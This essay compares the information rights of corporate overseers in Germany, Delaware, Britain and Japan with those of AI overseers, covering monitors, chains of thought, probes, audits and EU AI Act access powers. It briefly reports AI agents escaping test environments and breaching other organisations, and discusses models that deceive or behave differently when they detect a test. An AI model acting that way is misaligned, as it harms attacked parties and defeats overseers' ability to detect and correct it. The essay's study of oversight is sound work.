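# What information an oversight system must be entitled to demand from the system it oversees

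## Overseers, the systems they oversee, and what a right to information contains

Oversight means checking another party's conduct and acting on the result. The overseer is the person, body or program that does the checking, and the overseen system is the party being checked, such as a company's management or an AI model. Company law has long provided for oversight. In a German stock corporation, for example, a supervisory board oversees the management board, which runs the company. Oversight of AI agents is much newer. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers often pair an agent with a monitor, a program (usually another AI model) that reviews the agent's behaviour and flags or blocks suspect actions.

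The supervisory board and the monitor have almost nothing in common as institutions, but each must judge a party that knows more than it does, and each gets much of its evidence from that party. The supervisory board reads the management board's reports, and the monitor reads text that the agent generates. Economists call this gap in knowledge information asymmetry, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes it in both human and artificial agents. It exists before the work begins, when an employer cannot tell how competent a candidate is, or a user cannot tell whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised business task. It persists afterwards, because direct checking is expensive and measures of performance can mislead. Kolt cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that people can never hope to check a specialist's work completely, because they delegate to the specialist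 for knowledge they lack.

Overseers may also be unaware of the gap. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes a common model of risk management in which operating managers handle risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal audit reports independently to the board. One criticism Schuett records is that the risk function may not realise it sees only what the operating managers choose to show. Staff who don't realise this would not know what to ask for.

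### Access, entitlement and use

An overseer has access when information reaches it. It has an information right when it is entitled to obtain information regardless of the holder's goodwill. Either can exist without the other, and much outside scrutiny of AI companies has rested on access alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers who give outside assessors non-public information typically do so through custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

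In the opposite case, the overseer has a right to inspect records that nobody has kept. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that a deployer (the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users) can in principle see everything that goes into the system, but may choose not to store it out of respect for users' privacy. A right to inspect records therefore usually needs a duty to create and keep them.

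An overseer must also be able to use the information it receives. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat an auditor's authority as a combination of model access, data (in their experiments, the number of queries the auditor may make) and computing power, and find that these can partly substitute for one another. Overseers need skill too. Schuett lists risk functions that lacked the expertise to challenge the people they were supposed to check among the past failures of the three-lines model.

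It also matters whom the overseer has a claim against. A developer's monitor reads an agent's records through a technical permission set by an engineer, without anyone asserting a legal right against the agent. This permission works much like an information right against the agent, provided the agent cannot change it. It gives the monitor only access, not a right against the developer, because the developer can switch it off. An outside auditor or regulator who wants secure access to the same records needs a legal right against the developer, under a contract or a statute.

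The law offers no equivalent claim against the model. Kolt notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law, obliges an agent to make reasonable efforts to give the principal (the party it acts for) facts that the principal would want. But the same text requires an agent to be a "person", meaning an individual, organisation, government body or other entity that can hold rights and obligations. An AI model does not currently qualify. Any duty to inform must therefore fall on the company or be built into the product as a technical permission.

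### The overseers of an AI system

The automated monitor is the overseer closest to the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, describes the use of one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Large developers combine several such checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that begins with checks on the model's internal activity, continues through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a human response. Monitors are often closely related to the agents they oversee. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) observes that they often come from the developer's own internal models, and accordingly lists their trustworthiness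 among the claims that an independent evaluator should test.

The developer's safety staff investigate the monitor's alerts and test models before release. They may have wide technical access, but they work for the company whose product they assess. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Some companies may add an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how its remit could cover a model's dangerous capabilities, logging, access controls and the board's own oversight.

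Goyal and colleagues describe a range of auditors, from a few evaluators who work inside the developer with significant access to many third-party auditors who have more independence but less access. A regulator can have the legal power to demand information, but only within the limits that the statute sets. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines these so narrowly that it did not require a report when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

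### The kinds of information

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort an auditor's access into broad types. Black-box access lets the auditor query a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access lets the auditor see and change them. Outside-the-box access covers how the company built the system and how people use it. A finer list of eight entries is more useful for overseeing agents at work.

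*Outputs* are the results that reach the user, such as an answer or a finished file. The *action log* records what an agent did, including its tool calls and their results. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, call monitoring actions alone a floor, meaning that it works for tasks in which a harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not sufficient by itself.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they act or answer. The full text is the *raw chain of thought*, and a *reasoning summary* is a shortened or filtered version provided in its place. The summary comes earlier in the list because it reveals less, and an overseer who receives only the summary cannot see what it leaves out. Taylor, Heitmann and their co-authors consider the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal at present. One reason for caution is that the written reasoning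 may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the model's answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with contributors from several leading developers, recommends monitoring this text but concedes that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

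*Activations and weights* are numbers inside the model. Training sets the weights, and the model computes activations as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as deception, from the activations. Simple probes are entering production use, but Taylor, Heitmann and their co-authors judge white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models as of January 2026.

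*Training and deployment records* include training data, source code, internal test results and details of where the system is in use. Casper and colleagues explain that an auditor can use these records to trace a fault to a dataset or to a decision the developer made.

The overseer must initiate the remaining two kinds. *Answers to questions* may come from the model or from the company's staff. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, researchers asked models follow-up questions and gave a monitor the reasoning behind the replies, which improved detection. Under Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, interviews with employees and a route for whistleblowers could let a third party verify claims about a model's design without seeing the design. *The overseer's own tests* use inputs that the overseer chooses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues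 that black-box access is the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited.

Each kind has a rough counterpart in an ordinary company, and each comparison breaks down somewhere.

| Kind of information | Company counterpart | Where the counterpart fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Products and published accounts | Accounts appear a few times a year; a model can produce more in a day than any person could read |
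| Action log | Ledgers, invoices and bank statements | A ledger holds what a clerk entered; software can record every step an agent takes |
| Reasoning summary | Management's report to the supervisory board | Managers can answer personally for a false report; a model cannot |
| Raw chain of thought | Drafts, e-mails and working notes | No one can read a manager's thoughts; a chain of thought comes closer, but may be unfaithful |
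| Activations and weights | Inspection of a plant or warehouse | An inspector recognises a crate of goods; activations carry no labels |
| Training and deployment records | Personnel files, policies and minutes | A file describes a manager's past; training produced the model itself |
| Answers to questions | Questions to managers at a board meeting | A manager who lies risks dismissal and a lawsuit; no one can sue a model |
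| The overseer's own tests | A surprise cash count | An overseer can repeat a test on a model thousands of times, but the model may behave differently when it detects one |

To decide how far to trust an item, wherever it falls in the list, the overseer needs to know whether it is independent evidence, meaning evidence that the overseen party neither produced nor could have altered. A bank's confirmation of a balance is independent of the company that holds the account. The operator of a booking website similarly has its own record of an agent's requests, although Chan and colleagues note that such a provider sees only the agent's activity involving its own service. Independence also depends on who is overseeing whom. A log that the developer's servers write, out of the agent's reach, is independent of the agent, but a regulator who is checking the developer should not treat it as independent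 evidence.

### Six questions for comparing information rights

A "right to inspect" may entitle an overseer to a great deal or to very little. The answers to six questions show how much, and the questions apply equally to a supervisory board's powers and a monitor's permissions.

1. What does the right cover? It may reach only some of the eight kinds of information, or only the products on sale and not the models in internal use.
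2. When can the overseer use it? Some rights run continuously, while others begin on request or only after an incident.
3. Does the information run through the overseen party? If so, that party may be able to select, shorten or delay it.
4. On what grounds can the holder refuse? Common grounds are trade secrets, privacy and security.
5. Can the overseer check the answer? This requires independent evidence, or at least a second source.
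6. What follows from refusal or falsehood? The consequence may be a fine, a dismissal, a halt to the agent's work, or nothing.

The grounds for refusal are often real. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used even ordinary query access to extract a model's training data and copy its abilities. Casper and colleagues propose a partial solution called de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. A company that refuses even this has a weaker case, at least if its objection is the risk of theft.

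The only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach gave the investigators valuable access, but their position was weak on most of the six questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They started only after the harm had occurred, and they covered seven questions agreed in advance. They depended on the company's premises and cooperation, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they lacked one way of checking what they learned. The breach also fell outside California's reporting duty, so OpenAI faced no penalty under that duty if it refused to provide information.

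### A working test of meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer can detect what matters and check it in time to act, without being steered by the party it watches.

For AI agents, the capacity to detect depends on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence whether a system is doing a given thing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved among the things an overseer may need to detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, because a chain of thought may omit much of the underlying computation and still reveal a plan to cheat.

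Overseers can check information to different degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They think the upper two levels are not yet feasible and that the best current practice is at the lowest.

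Some overseers have much more time to act than others. A supervisory board that learns of a bad acquisition before the contract is signed may have weeks to stop it, whereas an AI agent can take several consequential steps before any human notices. Speed matters especially for AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were untrustworthy. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* gives blocking a suspicious output and rolling it back as examples of such safeguards, and these need the relevant information within moments. An investigator working after an incident can take longer, provided the findings come before the company repeats the mistake.

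Steering can look innocent, as when a management board chooses what goes into its report. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows an auditor's test questions can adjust the model's answers to those questions and leave the underlying flaw in place. The model itself may also distort the results. Apollo Research (2026) describes the danger that a model capable of both deception and recognising a test will appear harmless during the evaluation and behave differently once in use. The result is then misleading even though the overseer chose the test and ran it without interference from the company.

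## What company law lets boards and auditors demand

German law has required every stock corporation to have a supervisory board since 1870, and it now regulates in unusual detail what that board may learn. The supervisory board appoints the members of the management board, can dismiss them for serious cause, and may require its approval for certain kinds of transaction. It cannot run the company, and nobody may sit on both boards at once. Under the Stock Corporation Act, the supervisory board of a listed company need only meet twice in each half-year. Its members therefore see little of the business first-hand and depend on the information they are given.

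### Reports to the German supervisory board

Under section 90 of the Act, the management board must report to the supervisory board without being asked. The reports must meet the standard of conscientious and faithful accounting, arrive as early as possible and normally be in text form. The Act sets minimum reporting frequencies, which a company can increase. Deutsche Telekom's *Information and Reporting Obligations of the Management Board to the Supervisory Board* gives the group's full schedule.

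| Subject | Deadline in section 90 | Deutsche Telekom's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Business policy and planning, including why results missed earlier targets | At least once a year, and promptly if the situation changes | Budget, financing plan and three-year plan once a year; strategy every quarter |
| Profitability | At the meeting on the annual accounts | Annual financial statements |
| Course of business, especially sales | At least every quarter | Revenue every month; economic situation every quarter |
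| Transactions that could strongly affect profitability or liquidity | If possible, early enough for the board to give its view first | Special report without delay |
| Other important events | To the chair, when they occur | Chief executive's reports to the chair, regularly and as required |
| Any matter concerning the company | On demand, at any time | On request, at any time |

Deutsche Telekom's schedule has 19 entries, including quarterly reports on risk, internal audit, legal compliance and cybersecurity, none of which section 90 lists separately. Under such a schedule, managers must report on cybersecurity every quarter, although they still decide how to describe it.

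The rule on major transactions matters most for prevention. If the supervisory board has reserved a type of transaction for its approval, an early report gives it time to refuse. The managers can then ask the shareholders to overrule the refusal, which requires three quarters of the votes cast.

The supervisory board may also demand a report at any time, including on dealings with affiliated companies. A single member can make this demand, but the report goes to the whole board. A majority therefore cannot block a sceptical member's demand, and the member cannot use it to collect information privately. Every member is entitled to know what the reports contain. A member who wants to discuss one urgently can require the chair to call a meeting within two weeks, and can call it themselves if the chair does not.

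Section 90 contains no list of grounds on which the management board may refuse. In particular, it has no exception for trade secrets.

### Inspection and direct contact with staff

All these reports come from the party under oversight, but Section 111(2) also lets the supervisory board itself inspect the company's books and records and examine its assets, including cash, securities and goods. The board can assign this task to one of its members or hire an expert for a particular job. An individual member has no such right without a mandate from the board.

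The managers are responsible for the company's books, so the books are not independent evidence about the managers. Inspecting the assets, for example by counting the money in the safe, comes closer to independent evidence, because a false entry in the ledger does not change the amount of cash. The supervisory board also engages the company's outside auditor. When that auditor attends a meeting as an expert, the managers stay away unless the board or committee considers their presence necessary.

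German lawyers traditionally held that a supervisory board should put its questions to the management board and approach employees directly only in exceptional cases, such as suspected misconduct at the top. In 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed, the legislature allowed limited direct access to employees. Section 107(4) applies to public-interest entities, which include listed companies and banks. It lets any member of the audit committee, the group of supervisory board members that oversees accounting and controls, obtain information from the heads of the departments responsible for those subjects. The request goes through the committee's chair, who must share the answer with all its members.

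This channel reaches only department heads, not their staff, and covers only matters within the committee's remit. The committee must also tell the management board without delay that it has obtained the information. The board cannot rewrite the answer, but a department head knows that the board will hear about the conversation.

The penalties for withholding information vary widely. If managers ignore their duties under section 90 or obstruct an inspection under section 111(2), the court that keeps the commercial register can impose coercive payments of up to €5,000 each on them. Dismissal or a claim for damages is probably a stronger deterrent, especially since managers facing such a claim must prove that they acted with proper care. Lying to an auditor can bring up to three years in prison, as can misrepresenting the company's affairs to the shareholders' meeting or in an overview of its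 assets. The Act does not create a separate offence of misleading the supervisory board.

### The duty to ask

A supervisory board can hold all these rights and not use them. *Urteil II ZR 78/24*, a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) from 14 October 2025, concerns a chairman who did almost exactly that.

The company's stated business was insurance, and it had been dormant in 2013 and 2014. From late April 2015 its management bought land at foreclosure auctions and resold it, which the articles of association did not allow. A customer bought two properties, on 6 September and 5 December 2015, but the company could not transfer ownership of either. The customer won a judgment against the company but recovered only part of the money. The customer then seized the company's claim for damages against the chairman of its supervisory board and sued for about €143,000.

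The chairman said that his supervision since November 2012 had consisted of asking the manager whether everything was all right when they happened to meet in the street or at the local bakery, and that the manager had said it was.

The appeal court agreed that this was a breach of duty, but found that it had not caused the loss. It reasoned that the supervisory board of a dormant company needed to check the bank account and annual accounts only once a year. On that timetable the chairman would have discovered the land deals around the end of 2015, too late to stop either sale.

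The Bundesgerichtshof rejected the timetable. Neither the articles, the shareholders nor the supervisory board can waive the quarterly report. A dormant company's report may be short, but it must at least cover whether business has resumed. A report on the second quarter of 2015 would have been due in July, or August at the latest, in time for the chairman to intervene before the first sale.

The court explained that the management board must deliver its reports without being asked, but the supervisory board cannot just wait for them. It must insist on any report that does not arrive. If a report seems unclear, incomplete or wrong, it must ask further questions and, where necessary, make its own enquiries. The supervisory board cannot escape liability by blaming the managers' poor reporting. Each member has this duty individually. In this case, the other two members had resigned by the autumn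 of 2012, which left the board unable to pass resolutions, and the court held that the remaining member had to be even more attentive. A member who faces a claim must also prove that the board had an adequate system for obtaining information.

According to the judgment, the conversations at the bakery did not count because nothing about them made clear to the manager that he was giving a formal account and could be liable for its contents. A formal request therefore serves both to obtain facts and to warn the person answering that a careless or false reply may have consequences.

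The court did not decide whether the chairman must pay, but sent the case back for the appeal court to reconsider causation and fault. On causation, the court also presumed that the company's boards would have acted dutifully unless the defendant shows otherwise. That presumption is a sensible way to decide who bears a loss, but it is weak evidence that a formal question would have uncovered the truth. A manager who was already making forbidden deals might also have lied in a quarterly report, so the chairman would have needed the bank statements too.

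A supervisory board's duty to monitor the company also increases greatly in a crisis, according to *Increased duties of a public company's supervisory board in crisis* (Reiter and Wallenborn-Weiß, 2026). The duty is milder in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Courts there require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and to respond to warnings, and the suits over Blue Bell's ice cream and Boeing's aircraft tested that requirement.

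### Directors and auditors in other countries

American companies have a single board, on which outside directors oversee the executives. Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law (as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) entitles any director to examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the Court of Chancery can order it to comply, and the company must prove that the purpose is improper. The law firm Morris James calls this access "virtually unfettered".

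A Delaware director acting alone can inspect records, whereas a member of a German supervisory board needs the board's mandate. However, the German board can also demand a written explanation, while Delaware's section 220(d) covers only records. Delaware courts have also allowed a company to withhold privileged legal advice from a director once the two are openly in conflict. Another limit appears in a recommended decision published by the Delaware Courts, in which a director sought records while refusing, in the lawsuit itself, to answer questions about a Medicaid fraud investigation at the company. As a sanction, the judicial officer made him prove that his main purpose was proper. He did so, but the officer recommended giving him only part of what he wanted, certain materials that the other directors had received.

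British law gives the outside auditor the broadest right to question people. The *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) gives an auditor access "at all times" to the company's books, accounts and vouchers, in whatever form the company holds them. The auditor may also require information and explanations from the company's officers and employees, from anyone who holds its books, and from its British subsidiaries and their staff. People who held these positions at the relevant time must answer even if they have since left. The auditor may ask for whatever information "he thinks necessary" to do the job.

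Parliament had extended this right to employees only a few years earlier, in 2004. Until then, the auditor of a British company could demand explanations only from its officers. The reform, under the heading *Auditors, accounts, directors' liabilities and investigations*, added employees and anyone accountable for the company's books. Britain and Germany thus made similar corrections, 17 years apart, to systems in which the overseer put its questions to the people at the top of the company. The British rule covers people much further down the hierarchy and does not require the auditor to notify the directors.

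Prosecutors cannot use people's compelled answers against them, except in a case about misleading the auditor, and nobody has to reveal legally privileged information. Section 501 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give the auditor a materially false or misleading statement, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Failing to answer without delay is a separate offence that carries a small fine, unless a prompt answer was not reasonably practicable.

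The auditor also has a remedy that does not depend on a prosecution. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, an auditor who could not get all the necessary information must report that fact. Shareholders and lenders then learn that something is missing, though not necessarily what, and for many companies this may be a more serious threat than the fine.

In the United States, section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. A complaint can alert the committee to a problem it had no reason to suspect, whereas a British auditor has to know whom to question. But the procedures depend on somebody who knows about the problem deciding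 to speak. The same section lets the committee hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, so it can investigate a complaint without relying on management's staff.

Section 303 forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction from fraudulently coercing, manipulating or misleading an outside auditor to make the financial statements materially misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, enforces this ban in civil proceedings. The ban makes it riskier to corrupt the information an auditor receives, but it does not give the auditor a right to any document.

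Many Japanese companies have a *kansayaku*, an internal overseer whom the shareholders elect to audit how the directors perform their duties. Japanese Law Translation, the government's translation service, translates the title as "company auditor". The Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association's *Revision of Code of Audit and Supervisory Board Member Auditing Standards* (2022) uses "Audit & Supervisory Board Member", following a change in the recommended translation. Both titles can mislead, because a *kansayaku* is neither an outside accountant nor a voting director.

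Article 381 of Japan's Companies Act lets a *kansayaku*, or company auditor, demand a report on the business from directors and employees at any time, or investigate the company's operations and finances directly. Where necessary, the investigation can extend to subsidiaries, which may refuse only on justifiable grounds. Directors who discover something likely to cause the company substantial harm must report it to the *kansayaku* immediately. Large companies usually have several *kansayaku*, who form their own board, but the board cannot stop a member from using these powers. A *kansayaku* thus has an individual right to information, like a Delaware director, and access to staff, like a British auditor. Obstructing an investigation carries an administrative fine of up to one million yen, which is modest for a large company. In some smaller companies, the articles of association limit the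 role to accounting, and the wider powers do not apply.

### Why shareholders may see less

Shareholders have weaker rights to information than the people they elect. In Germany, a shareholder may question the management board at the general meeting, but is entitled only to answers needed to judge an item on the agenda. Section 131 lists seven grounds for refusing. The broadest allows the management board to withhold an answer that, by prudent business judgment, could cause the company more than insignificant harm. A shareholder who is refused an answer can have the question and the reason for the refusal recorded in the minutes, and can ask a court within two weeks to order an answer.

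Delaware narrowed its stockholders' rights in March 2025. Before the change, a stockholder with a proper purpose could ask for the company's books and records without a statutory definition of what those words covered, and courts sometimes ordered companies to produce e-mails. The amended section 220 defines the phrase through nine categories, most of them formal documents:

- the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws
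- minutes of stockholders' meetings, communications to stockholders generally and annual financial statements, in each case for the past three years
- minutes of the board and its committees, and the materials they received in connection with their decisions
- certain agreements between the company and its stockholders
- questionnaires on the independence of directors and officers

The stockholder must make the demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose, and must describe both the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity". The records must relate specifically to that purpose. The company may black out anything that does not and restrict how the stockholder uses the rest. To obtain anything beyond the list, the stockholder must normally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential.

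That standard is difficult for an outsider to meet, because it requires proof about documents the outsider has not seen. In *Robert F. Moran v. Unation, Inc*, a Court of Chancery decision, Wright (2025) recalls the Delaware Supreme Court's observation that the company is likely to be the only participant who knows which records are relevant. The process therefore relies on the company taking part in good faith. Unation, which runs a platform for finding events, failed to do so. It rejected a demand from its largest outside stockholder, a former chief executive, and then did not defend the lawsuit properly. Wright accordingly treated the stockholder's well-pleaded allegations as true, found that they met even the higher standard, and awarded him nearly all the records he had requested. The stockholder would have had a much harder task if Unation had appeared and contested the need for each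 document.

Directors and shareholders have different information rights partly because directors have a duty of confidentiality. Members of a German supervisory board must keep the company's secrets, and disclosing one without authority can bring up to a year in prison, or two years if the company is listed. A shareholder owes no comparable general duty, may work for a competitor and can sell the shares the next day. German law also provides that information given to one shareholder in that capacity outside the meeting must be given to any other shareholder who asks for it at the meeting. Answering one shareholder is therefore close to publishing the answer, so it makes sense to let the company withhold harmful information from shareholders but not from the supervisory board.

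In companies with public owners, a supervisory board member put forward by a local authority may report to that authority despite the usual duty of secrecy. The officials who receive the report then have a duty of secrecy themselves.

Confidentiality only partly explains why directors can see more than stockholders. A Delaware stockholder who accepts strict confidentiality terms still gets no more than the nine categories without meeting the higher standard. Morris James treats directors' broad access as the counterpart of their fiduciary duties, meaning their legal obligation to act in the interests of the company and its stockholders. Directors must supervise the company and may be liable for doing it badly, which gives them a claim to information that passive investors lack. Companies also have a less principled reason to resist stockholders' requests, because the records often become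 evidence in lawsuits against their directors.

Lawmakers have partly filled the gap by letting shareholders have an auditor examine the company for them. Britain's *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006) lets holders of 10% of the shares require an audit at certain companies that would otherwise be exempt. In Germany, the general meeting can appoint a special auditor to investigate particular events. If the majority refuses, holders of 1% of the capital, or of shares worth €100,000, can ask a court to appoint one, provided the facts justify suspecting dishonesty or gross violations of the law or the articles. The special auditor may examine the books and assets and demand explanations from members of both boards. Shareholders see only the auditor's report, and a court can let the company leave certain facts out of it if the company's overriding interests require this and the facts are not indispensable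 for showing the wrongdoing.

The intermediary can see more than the shareholders because it is bound to secrecy, but shareholders then have to trust someone else's judgment of what they need to know. Secrecy can also keep one overseer from checking another, as American inspectors found when they sought foreign audit firms' working papers.

### The duty to keep books

All four countries back their inspection rights with a separate duty to create and keep records. In Germany, section 91 makes the management board responsible for this duty and also requires it to set up a monitoring system to identify threats to the company's survival early. British companies must keep records that show and explain their transactions, and officers responsible for a failure to do so commit an offence. US federal law requires companies with publicly traded securities to keep books that reflect their transactions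 accurately and in reasonable detail. Japanese companies must keep accurate accounting books and retain them for ten years.

The duty applies even when a company is not audited. If a small British company claims an exemption from audit, the *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* requires its directors to acknowledge on the balance sheet that they remain responsible for its accounting records. The records therefore exist if shareholders later demand an audit or an investigator arrives.

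Records must also be readable. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 224. Form of records* requires a company with electronic records to convert them into clearly legible paper form for anyone entitled to inspect them. A company therefore cannot satisfy the right to inspect by handing over a database that the inspector cannot open.

Under Delaware's 2025 amendment, if a company lacks records such as minutes or annual financial statements, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", to the extent necessary for the stockholder's purpose. Without this rule, a company could reduce what its stockholders may see by keeping poor minutes. The remedy is partial because a court can order a company to produce only what somebody wrote down in some form.

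Legislators designed bookkeeping duties around money and formal decisions, so the duties produce good records of payments and resolutions but much poorer records of why a manager acted. This limitation matters for any comparison with AI. The German supervisory board can demand a report of the manager's reasons, but the manager will have written that account after acting.

### The regimes compared

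The table uses the six questions to compare information rights across the regimes. The American row covers the rules for audit committees and auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley.

| Holder of the right | What does it cover? | When? | Through the overseen party? | Grounds for refusal | Can the holder check the answer? | Refusal or falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German supervisory board | Any company matter; books and assets | At fixed intervals and on demand | Reports, yes; inspections and talks with department heads, less so | None listed | Yes, by examining assets, sending experts or using the auditor | Coercive payments up to €5,000; dismissal; damages |
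| Delaware director | All corporate records | On request | Yes, the company produces the records | Improper purpose; legal privilege in an open conflict | Only against other records | Court order |
| British auditor | Books, accounts and vouchers; explanations from staff and others | At all times | Partly; the auditor can question employees directly | Legal privilege | Yes, by comparing records with several people's answers | Fine for delay; up to two years in prison for deception; a disclosure in the audit report |
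| US audit committee | Complaints about accounting and auditing | Whenever someone complains | No, if the channel bypasses management | Not applicable, since employees choose to speak | Yes, with its own paid advisers | Possible delisting if there is no channel; civil action for misleading the auditor |
| Japanese company auditor | Operations and finances, including subsidiaries where necessary | At any time | Partly; the auditor can question employees and investigate | For subsidiaries, justifiable grounds | Yes, by direct investigation | Fine of up to one million yen for obstruction |
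| German shareholder | Answers necessary to judge an agenda item | At the general meeting | Yes | Seven, including harm to the company | Only through a special auditor | Court order; up to three years in prison for misrepresentation to the meeting |
| Delaware stockholder | Nine categories of records | On sworn demand, with a lawsuit possible after five business days | Yes, and the company may redact | Improper purpose; vague or unrelated request | Rarely | Court order |

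## What overseers of AI may demand under laws, contracts and product design

The European Union's overseer of advanced AI models gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. In the United States, several states now require AI developers to publish or report information, and Illinois requires outside audits. Businesses that build on a developer's model see, for the most part, only what the product displays.

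### Requests for documents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, from high-risk AI systems, which serve sensitive purposes such as border control and law enforcement. The European Commission oversees the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities oversee most high-risk systems.

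*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that developers must draw up under the Act, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The article lists no grounds for refusal. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

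The Commission's right to ask questions is narrower than a German supervisory board's, which covers any matter concerning the company. The Commission's questions must concern compliance, and its officials must know enough to specify what they want. The questions also go to the people who legally represent the company, much as British auditors could question only a company's officers until 2004. As Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. Employees who use it could alert the office to problems it had no reason to ask about.

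Developers have had to meet the Act's obligations since August 2025. In the year before enforcement began, the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them, and these remain "a first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft and monitor their use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, using its own right to information to find out what other overseers can see.

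The Commission made more requests in October, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

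If a developer ignores a first request, the Commission can send another and fine the developer only if it fails to answer that one too, according to Euractiv. Fines for breaching the Act can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover, which for a large developer is far more than the €5,000 coercive payments available against German managers.

By early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

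Any case may depend on whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have doubted this. If the experts are correct, the Commission's rights may be weakest when a developer knows least about what a new model will do.

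### Access to the model itself

The developer supplies the documents, so the Commission also needs a way to check them. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts can prompt such an investigation. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or through other technical means, including source code.

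The Commission spelled out these means in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may extend to:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the state of the system during an interaction, which evaluators may inspect and change
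- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

If a developer's staff can read the raw chain of thought or run probes on the activations, the Commission should be able to do so too. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and within that limit the developer must not impose technical constraints that would materially impede it.

The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging how evaluators use the model, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions from the developer, but does not stop the model from recognising a test.

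The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. These measures let it act before a full investigation ends, but not fast enough to interrupt an agent during a task.

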